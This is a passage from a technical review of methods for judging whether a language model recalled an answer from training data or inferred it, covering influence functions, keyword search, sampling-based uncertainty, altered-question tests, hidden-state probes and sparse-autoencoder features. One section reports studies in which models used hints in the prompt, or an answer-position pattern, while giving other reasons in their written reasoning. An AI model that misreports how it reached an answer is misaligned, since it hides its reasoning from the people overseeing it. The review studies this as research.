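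The one-weight model has the same problem. Influence would be concentrated for a birthday stated in one document but not for Lindgren's birthplace, even though a model is more likely to have stored the birthplace. Sampling makes a low score even less informative, because the only document that states the birthday may not be in the sample. High concentration in a document that states the answer would still be useful evidence that the model recalled the answer from that document.

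Comparing related questions seems more promising. Ruis and colleagues found that a document's influence on one slope question strongly predicted its influence on another, but there was no such relationship between most of the factual questions. An investigator could therefore ask the same kind of question with different details and check whether the same documents rank highly each time. If they do, the model probably used a shared method. Similar wording could also produce a match, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Most of those did not share influential documents, though shared formatting explained some of the original match.

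### Why keyword search finds more supporting text

If influence functions can trace facts to their sources, the passages they rank highest should usually state the fact. Chang and colleagues tested this on a model with 8 billion weights and the 160 billion tokens of web text it was trained on. They searched all 365 million passages for 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, and used another model to judge whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. They compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses.

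To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average change for the top ten passages.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its Hessian estimate | 39.3% | +1.95% |
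| Also without scaling gradients to equal length | 1.5% | +0.04% |

Keyword search can find passages that state a fact more easily than TrackStar can. A passage that states where Carleton College is will nearly always contain the words "Carleton College", which BM25 matches directly. TrackStar has to detect the same connection in a compressed gradient that combines the effects of every token in the passage. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same passages for a model that had never trained on them.

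Matlin and colleagues distinguish between corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, and contributive attribution, which finds the data that shaped the model's behaviour. BM25 provides only corroborative attribution.

Many of TrackStar's top passages did not state the fact but may still have made the answer more likely. For example, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing from the name, as in the Lindgren example.

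They saw a similar pattern when they traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer, often because it was also correct, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais. Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction. Their test supports this for further training, but it is weak evidence about how the model first learned the fact. The model had already trained on every passage twice, so one more step on a passage it had learned well would change little. They suspect a similar effect in their rankings, where passages that state the fact became less common for facts that appeared at least 10,000 times.

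BM25 can also beat TrackStar at finding influential passages. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods using a small model trained on 230 million tokens from Wikipedia. One training step on BM25's top passage changed the probability of a generated sentence by an average of 159%, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's top passage and 1.6% for a random passage.

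Berdoz and colleagues' comparison differs slightly because they counted decreases as well as increases and left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the questions. Their own method trains one version of the model slightly towards the answer and another slightly away from it, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two. On Wikipedia, its top passage had a slightly smaller effect than BM25's, but it did better than BM25 when they used three or more passages. They also tested four sentences with a model trained on literary texts, removing the top passages for those sentences from the training data and retraining the model. Removing their own method's passages had the largest effect, although four sentences is a very small test.

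### Tests where researchers know the source

These comparisons don't show whether the top-ranked passages taught the model the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* addresses this by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so only the added documents can have taught them. Its benchmark, CATT, includes made-up functions that always return the same value. The researchers ask the model for a function's output in wording that none of the documents use. If N documents teach the fact, a method's score, called recall, is the share of those documents that appear among the N it ranks highest.

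When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall for TRAK, another gradient-based method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding distractors, which were documents worded like the question but about an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were unique.

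Part of the cause is the loss that these methods use. Standard training uses cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The alternative in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

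If a model gives the token that states the fact a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that token's cross-entropy loss is a hundredth the size of the gradient of its log-odds. Less predictable tokens keep larger gradients, even if they have nothing to do with the fact, so they dominate the average over the whole document.

The researchers used log-odds gradients and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, simple gradient comparison had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and both together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the settings, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

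Taking out the factor 1 − p makes the methods much better at finding the documents that taught a fact, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing each document. The factor is small because the model has already learned the token, which is one reason why adding or removing one document would make little difference.

A retraining test suggests that the new scores are better for choosing groups of documents to remove. On a separate set of facts, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. When they deleted the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% with the log-odds version of TRAK, compared with 8% with the original. With EK-FAC, the two changes together made accuracy fall by 46% instead of 30%. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so its benefit may depend on how the documents present the fact.

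Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact a model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both of the fact's entities, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity was very common. They then trained new models on the remaining text.

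Among facts with at least ten supporting mentions, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points for the first model, from 18.8%, and 3.2 points for the Wikipedia model, from 20.5%. The net drops were small because gains offset many of the losses. The Wikipedia model originally answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts correctly. Its retrained version got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%, but got roughly 160 others right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the text, for example, a model is less likely to give it as the capital of another country. They trained only one model on each version of the text, so chance probably explains some of the gains and losses.

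They then checked whether influence methods could find the removed sentences for facts that only the original model had learned. They ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the correct statement than a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". On average, at most 35% of the top ten sentences for the first model mentioned both entities, compared with at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, followed closely by K-FAC, and GradSim did worst.

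BM25 did worse than the best influence method here, mainly because it had to compare the correct statement with a false one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 simply ranked sentences that mention France highest. It did substantially better when it ranked sentences for the correct statement alone.

With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Sindlinger and colleagues consider this partly reasonable, because sentences that name one entity are much more common and can make an answer more likely in general. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These fragments probably ranked highly because scaling gradients to equal length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

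The same ambiguity would arise when investigating a single answer. If the top-ranked sentences for Lindgren's birthplace merely mention Sweden, the model may have guessed a common country, or it may have learned the fact so well that the documents stating it no longer rank highly.

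## What the model's outputs reveal: confidence, consistency and altered questions

Without the training corpus or the weights, an investigator can still test an answer using the model's outputs and sometimes its token probabilities. Researchers mostly judge these methods by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, so even a high AUROC doesn't show that a method can detect recall.

### Average log-probability

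The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so a long answer gets a low probability even if the model is confident at each step. Average log-probability, which predicted right answers better than corpus counts did, corrects for this. It adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and divides by T, the number of tokens. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, convert the result back into a probability:

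p̄ = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T]

Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35, but p̄ is 0.9.

This measure mixes confidence in a fact with confidence in its wording. A model may consistently give Helsinki as Tove Jansson's birthplace but be equally likely to start its answer with "Helsinki" or "She". The first token then has a probability of only about 0.5, which lowers the average even though the city is the same either way.

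Post-training also makes a high probability a less reliable sign that an answer is right. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average probability of at least 0.95. The post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. They also gave many more right answers with that much confidence, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose by less than those multiples. By the paper's counts, a confident answer was right 96% to 97% of the time with the base models and 74% to 89% of the time with the post-trained ones.

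The chat format accounts for part of the difference. Post-trained models still made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models when both received the same plain prompts. The exact multiples are uncertain, because the post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in one comparison and 924 in another on the same questions.

### Asking again and grouping the answers

Sampling methods need only the model's answers. An investigator asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero, a setting that makes the model pick each token with some randomness. If the answers agree, the model is less likely to be guessing.

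Comparing the answers word for word would count "Helsinki" and "In Helsinki, Finland" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could detect some hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), these were confabulations, meaning arbitrary wrong answers that tend to change from one sample to the next. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation:

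1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p, and add up −p ln p over all the groups.

Suppose a model answers "Where was Tove Jansson born?" ten times, in ten different wordings:

| Meaning | Number of answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
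|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Stockholm | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Turku | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **0.90** |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, if they all differed in meaning. A method that compared exact wordings would give 2.30 here. Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. If one answer is just "Finland", a strict comparison would count it as different from "Helsinki", because "Helsinki" implies "Finland" but not the reverse.

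Semantic entropy is no longer the best of these methods. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's outputs, on four models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76 on three sets of open-ended questions. Methods that measure how strongly the answers support each other, without sorting them into strict groups, reached 0.78.

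Two methods of that kind, Deg and EigV, also ranked first when *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods, mostly on small models. The probability of the whole answer came next, although it needs only one sample. The results depended heavily on the task. With Qwen3-1.7B, Deg had an AUROC of 0.70 on TriviaQA but only 0.46 on school mathematics problems that the model had to answer without showing any working. The second figure is imprecise because the model got very few of those problems right.

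### Wrong answers that never change

Sampling fails to detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when separating right answers from errors that varied across samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 when separating them from self-consistent errors.

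The test almost guarantees that collapse, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, and right answers can't show much more agreement than that. The results for token probability are more informative because it wasn't used to select the errors. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers a model repeats every time are wrong. Tan and colleagues found that these self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew, while errors that vary became much rarer. Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Huang and colleagues resampled each confident error from their post-trained models ten times, and 68% of them came back unchanged. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones.

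Some of these errors may be popular falsehoods that the model recalls, but probably not most of them. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. If most of the errors were common misconceptions that both models had stored, the models should agree more often. However, Llama is five times the size of Qwen and may just have known more of the answers.

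Consistency is even less useful for telling recall from interpolation. A model that stored Astrid Lindgren's birthplace and a model that infers it from her name could both answer "Sweden" ten times out of ten, with a high probability each time. Low entropy makes a guess less likely, but it doesn't favour recall over interpolation. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high entropy shows that a model is uncertain but not why. A request with many good answers, such as "Name a Swedish author", also produces high entropy, even if the model recalls every author it names.

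Rewording the question is a better test for a guess than repeating it, because a guess may depend on a single phrase. SPUQ, one of the methods Wang and Zhang tested, uses the original question and four reworded versions. Its average AUROC for finding errors was 0.78, level with the best methods that only repeat the question, so rewording gave no clear advantage there. But models give many wrong answers consistently, and the comparison didn't measure how well SPUQ detects guesses.

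### Sorting errors by consistency and confidence

Consistency and token probability can disagree, so using both reveals more than using either alone. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers into four types:

| | Answer changes between samples | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift | Entrenched |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation | Knotted |

Sampling can detect drift and confabulation, and token probability can detect confabulation and knotted errors. Neither can detect an entrenched error. A separate judge model might, unless it has learned the same falsehood.

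Chauhan tested this with Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all far behind current models. In one test of 500 questions with no known answer, the models responded with confident fabrications 88% to 93% of the time. For each model, the best sampling method, the best probability method and the best judge did little or no better than chance at separating these fabrications from acceptable responses, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59.

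Chauhan attributes the failure to the models repeating their fabrications with high confidence, which leaves these methods nothing to detect. The evidence for repetition is reasonable for Llama-3-8B, where 62% of the responses counted as entrenched. For the other two models, the highest-scoring sampling method checked for identical wording and gave every response a score of zero. A constant score can't distinguish between responses, whether or not the models repeated themselves. So the experiment shows that the detectors failed, but not that they failed for the same reason in all three models.

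The results for obscure people are more relevant to recall. PopQA questions follow fixed templates, such as asking for a person's occupation. Chauhan reports that GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes gave the most common answer to a template, such as "politician", and repeated it confidently. This is crude interpolation, but consistency and confidence can't distinguish it from recall. Associated hallucinations can be just as stable. These are false answers driven by a strong learned link, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

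Questions about popular people also mostly fell into the entrenched group, which Chauhan counts as support for the scheme. But the popular, rare and middling groups together contain 499 of the 500 questions, so the percentages appear to include correct answers. A question would also fall into the entrenched group if the model recalled a well-attested fact.

### Changing a detail of the question

A model that works out its answer should give a different one when an important detail of the question changes, whereas a model that recalls the answer to a familiar question may repeat the old one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this difference to check whether models had memorised school mathematics problems. It also rewords problems without changing their meaning, which should not affect a model that reasons but may disrupt one that relies on memory.

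If a model is asked for 48,317 + 26,594 and correctly answers 74,911, changing the second number to 26,595 should change its answer to 74,912. If it still answers 74,911, it has probably recalled the old answer, though it could also have made an arithmetic mistake.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times without extended reasoning. On average, they got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered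 versions right, so the altered riddles were not inherently harder.

The drop could mean that the models recalled the original answers, or that they learned a general rule that questions worded like riddles contain a trick. Applying that rule to a new riddle would be interpolation. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick, which fits both explanations.

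Fascendini and colleagues therefore measured how well each model had memorised each riddle. They gave it the first 40% of the original, asked it to continue word for word and scored how closely the result matched the real text, from 0 to 1. They then tested whether this score predicted accuracy, allowing for differences between models and between riddles:

| Version of the riddle | Odds ratio per standard deviation of memorisation | 95% confidence interval |
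|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.43 | 1.10 to 1.84 |
| Altered | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.90 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a right answer. If a model had a 50% chance of solving either version of a riddle, a memorisation score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered version.

This is good evidence of recall because the two effects run in opposite directions. If memorised riddles were just easier, or models that memorise more were just better, we would expect higher accuracy on both versions. A general habit of looking for tricks would explain errors on altered riddles, but those errors wouldn't obviously depend on how well a model can recite the original. They might depend on it somewhat, because the wording of the most famous riddles may also suggest a trick most strongly.

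The same evidence is weak for a single riddle, because a fall from 50% to 43% across thousands of answers is little help in judging any one of them. The models also differed greatly in how they used what they had memorised. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the originals almost word for word, but Claude's accuracy fell from 97.7% on the originals to 34.6% on the altered versions, while Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. Gemini could evidently memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly, so a right answer to an altered question doesn't show that the model worked out the original.

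A wrong answer to an altered question is more informative if it is exactly the answer to the original. If a model says the cowboy's horse is called Sunday when the altered riddle says he left on Monday, it has probably recalled the old riddle. Fascendini and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right and whether it relied on a trick, but their main results don't separate repeats of the old answer from newly invented tricks.

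This method also needs a question whose answer can be worked out. If we change "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" to ask about another author, the model can answer correctly only if it has stored that author's birthplace or makes a lucky inference. Its answer reveals little about how it arrived at "Sweden" for Lindgren.

### Changing what comes before the text

Another test leaves the text alone and adds an example before it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, developed this method, called CoDeC, to find out whether a model has trained on a particular dataset, such as a benchmark. It needs token probabilities and works as follows:

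1. Calculate the average log-probability of one item from the dataset.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat this for every item. The dataset's score is the percentage of items whose average fell.

With an unfamiliar dataset, the added example usually helps because it shows the model the format and style of what follows. If the model learned these in training, the example offers little new information and may disrupt a memorised sequence. Across 13 models with known training data, the score separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the best of three older methods.

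Almost all of that accuracy comes from averaging. Most datasets in one comparison scored between 0% and 60%, so an item's probability can easily fall even if the model never saw it. Suppose the probability falls for 95% of items in a dataset the model trained on and 40% of items in an unseen one. The two datasets are easy to tell apart with 100 items, but a fall on a single item would raise a 50% chance that the model trained on the dataset to only about 70%.

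Even a reliable result for one item would not show that the model had seen that item. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. The method detects familiarity with a kind of text, which could support interpolation as easily as recall. Also, a single answer in a conversation usually doesn't belong to a dataset that could supply the other example.

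### Asking the model about its own answer

The simplest test is to ask the model how confident it is. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, having a model reason, answer and then state its confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.72. Asking for several possible answers, with probabilities that add up to 1, raised this to 0.77. Repeating that request five times and averaging the results raised it to 0.83, well above semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang caution that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training. Even when stated confidence is accurate, it concerns whether the answer is right, not how the model arrived at it.

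In *Mirage of Mastery*, a paper from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Kale argues that familiar solutions lead models to overestimate their own ability. Kale had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write science, technology, engineering and medicine problems that they judged they could solve. Software then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into another language and changed the numbers by about 15%, and experts removed versions that had become harder. The models could either answer each altered problem or declare it beyond their abilities. Claude rejected 46% of the altered problems and GPT-4o rejected 79%.

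These reversals show that the models' judgements of their own ability were very unstable, but the link to memorisation is an inference, because Kale did not measure whether the models had memorised the original problems. If the altered problems were as easy as the originals, a rejection could also mean that the model underrated itself on the new version. The prompt for judging the altered problems also differed from the one used for the originals, which could account for some of the reversals.

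A more direct approach is to ask the model how it arrived at its answer, but its explanation can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and also asked it to explain the sum. It described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method they had found. The explanation probably came from training text about how people add.

Other experiments have found similar gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In another study, the first option was correct in every example. The models picked up this pattern but usually gave other reasons for their choices.

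A self-report can also be accurate without giving any special insight into the model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. A model that says it recalled the capital of France may be right only because anyone would expect a model to have stored that fact.

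Some evidence suggests that models have limited access to their own internal states. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. It also cites a study of judgements about language in which a model's apparent advantage in describing itself mostly disappeared after researchers accounted for similarity between models. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's hidden states without changing the prompt, then asked the model whether and where a disturbance had occurred. They also identified internal components that influenced its reports.

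Noticing a planted disturbance is a different task from telling whether an answer was recalled or worked out. To test the second ability, researchers could fine-tune a model on documents containing invented facts, then ask some questions whose answers the documents state and others that require combining several documents. After each answer, the model would report whether it had recalled the answer or worked it out. A second model without that training would classify the same questions and answers, to show how well the two kinds can be told apart from their wording alone.

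*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) includes another useful control, which removes the question and answer before asking the model to reflect, so the model can't base its report on reading them. If the fine-tuned model still classified its answers better than the second model, its reports would be evidence of how it had produced them.

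## Reading from hidden states whether the model knows the answer

An investigator who has a model's weights can examine its hidden states instead of asking it how it reached an answer. The hidden states the model computes while reading a question and writing an answer may differ between right and wrong answers, and a probe can learn to detect the difference.

### Training a correctness probe

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to predict, before writing anything, whether they could answer a question. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, for example, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the labels with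 it. On new trivia questions, a model with 52 billion weights separated the questions it usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864.

A high score did not necessarily mean the model had stored the answer. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the score was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They also mention a question that asks for any composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) up to 100. A model picking numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so it would appear to know the answer.

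Researchers now usually leave the model unchanged and train only a small probe:

1. Ask the model a few hundred questions and record its hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, often with another language model as the judge.
3. Find a weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
4. Test the probe on questions that played no part in its training.

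The usual formula turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input for such probes on seven question sets, using models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Simple linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were often enough to train them. Probes did better when their training labels came from a language model's judgements than when they came from word overlap with a reference answer.

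The choice of token matters too, because a long reply may contain the answer in only one or two words. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) describes a method that locates those words, then considers the token before them, their first and last tokens, and the token after them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also reads the token after the answer, and compares it with three other positions across 7,227 trivia trials.

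### Is the probe reading the model or the question?

A probe can perform well just by learning which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two 12-billion-weight models trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average score was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The scores therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

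*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. On a set of 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers. On questions about obscure facts it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the noise. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA.

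Model size does not explain the gap, since moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B changed the margin by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other models describe no such stage. That training may have strengthened the signal, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this. A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with how well the question alone predicts the result.

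### Features for familiar names

A correctness probe finds a pattern that matches its labels but doesn't reveal what the pattern represents. Sparse autoencoders can help with this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and the number of non-zero entries. Each entry is called a feature and has its own direction, d, in the space of hidden states. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that makes it active. They can also steer the model by changing a hidden state x to x + αd, where α sets the strength of the change, and seeing how the output changes.

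In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between, then looked for features that were active for one group but not the other.

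One feature was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features worked for all four types of name and were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were more active on these titles and the known-name features were less active.

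Steering showed that the features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model's chat version, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent an answer, as happened with a question about Wilson Brown that the model normally declined to answer.

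Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are part of the explanation. Some carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less information from the name, even when the model knew it.

These experiments used pushes about twice as large as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. A push may also change only how a reply starts. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal and got refusal-like openings for most of its wrong answers, but only about a third of the replies ended up as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden state gave the same result. Pushing the other way turned refusals mostly into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control whether Qwen3-1.7B attempts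 an answer, not whether it has the fact.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicted errors when the chat model did answer. It was active on ordinary text about missing information, such as news that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but leaves many errors undetected.

### Why a familiar name can produce a false answer

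Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that wrote "Pickleball" as Michael Batkin's sport when they left out the chat format. In the chat format it declines to answer, and they traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so the model declines by default. Unfamiliar names activate them more strongly. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

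This arrangement can fail when a model recognises a name but has not stored the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. The guess was reasonable because the paper is famous in Karpathy's field. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

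Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active on the Karpathy question. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This is good evidence that familiarity with the name helped produce the false answer.

The account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. For a single answer, an active known-name feature is evidence that the model learned something about the subject, but much weaker evidence that it stored the specific fact it gave.

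### Errors that look like recall

If familiarity with a subject can lead to both right and wrong answers, a probe that detects familiarity will miss some errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used 12,293 queries built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

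The researchers divided the wrong answers into two kinds according to how much they depended on the subject. They blocked later tokens from attending to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
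|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

They then trained probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each. They also tested two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. The table gives the AUROC of each for LLaMA:

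| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral gave a similar result, with the hidden state at the last token reaching an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. Comparing five sampled answers to each question did not solve the problem either, since the AUROCs for LLaMA were 0.84 and 0.62 respectively.

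The hidden states show the same pattern. By layer 25, those for different correct answers had diverged to an average similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Hidden states for associated errors were about as varied. Those for unassociated errors stayed more similar, at about 0.5, apparently because they contained less information about the particular person and more about the type of question.

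Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse when it would otherwise be wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, no better than its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated-error questions only to 33%.

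Associated errors were more common for popular people, who may also be the people users ask about most. These errors made up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the people with the most Wikipedia views, compared with 1% for those with the fewest. Even in the most popular group, unassociated errors, which are easily detected, were more than twice as common, at 34% of answers.

### Do hidden states show truth or association?

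Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned associations, not whether its answer is true. Their results support this, but the way they sorted the errors makes the contrast look sharper.

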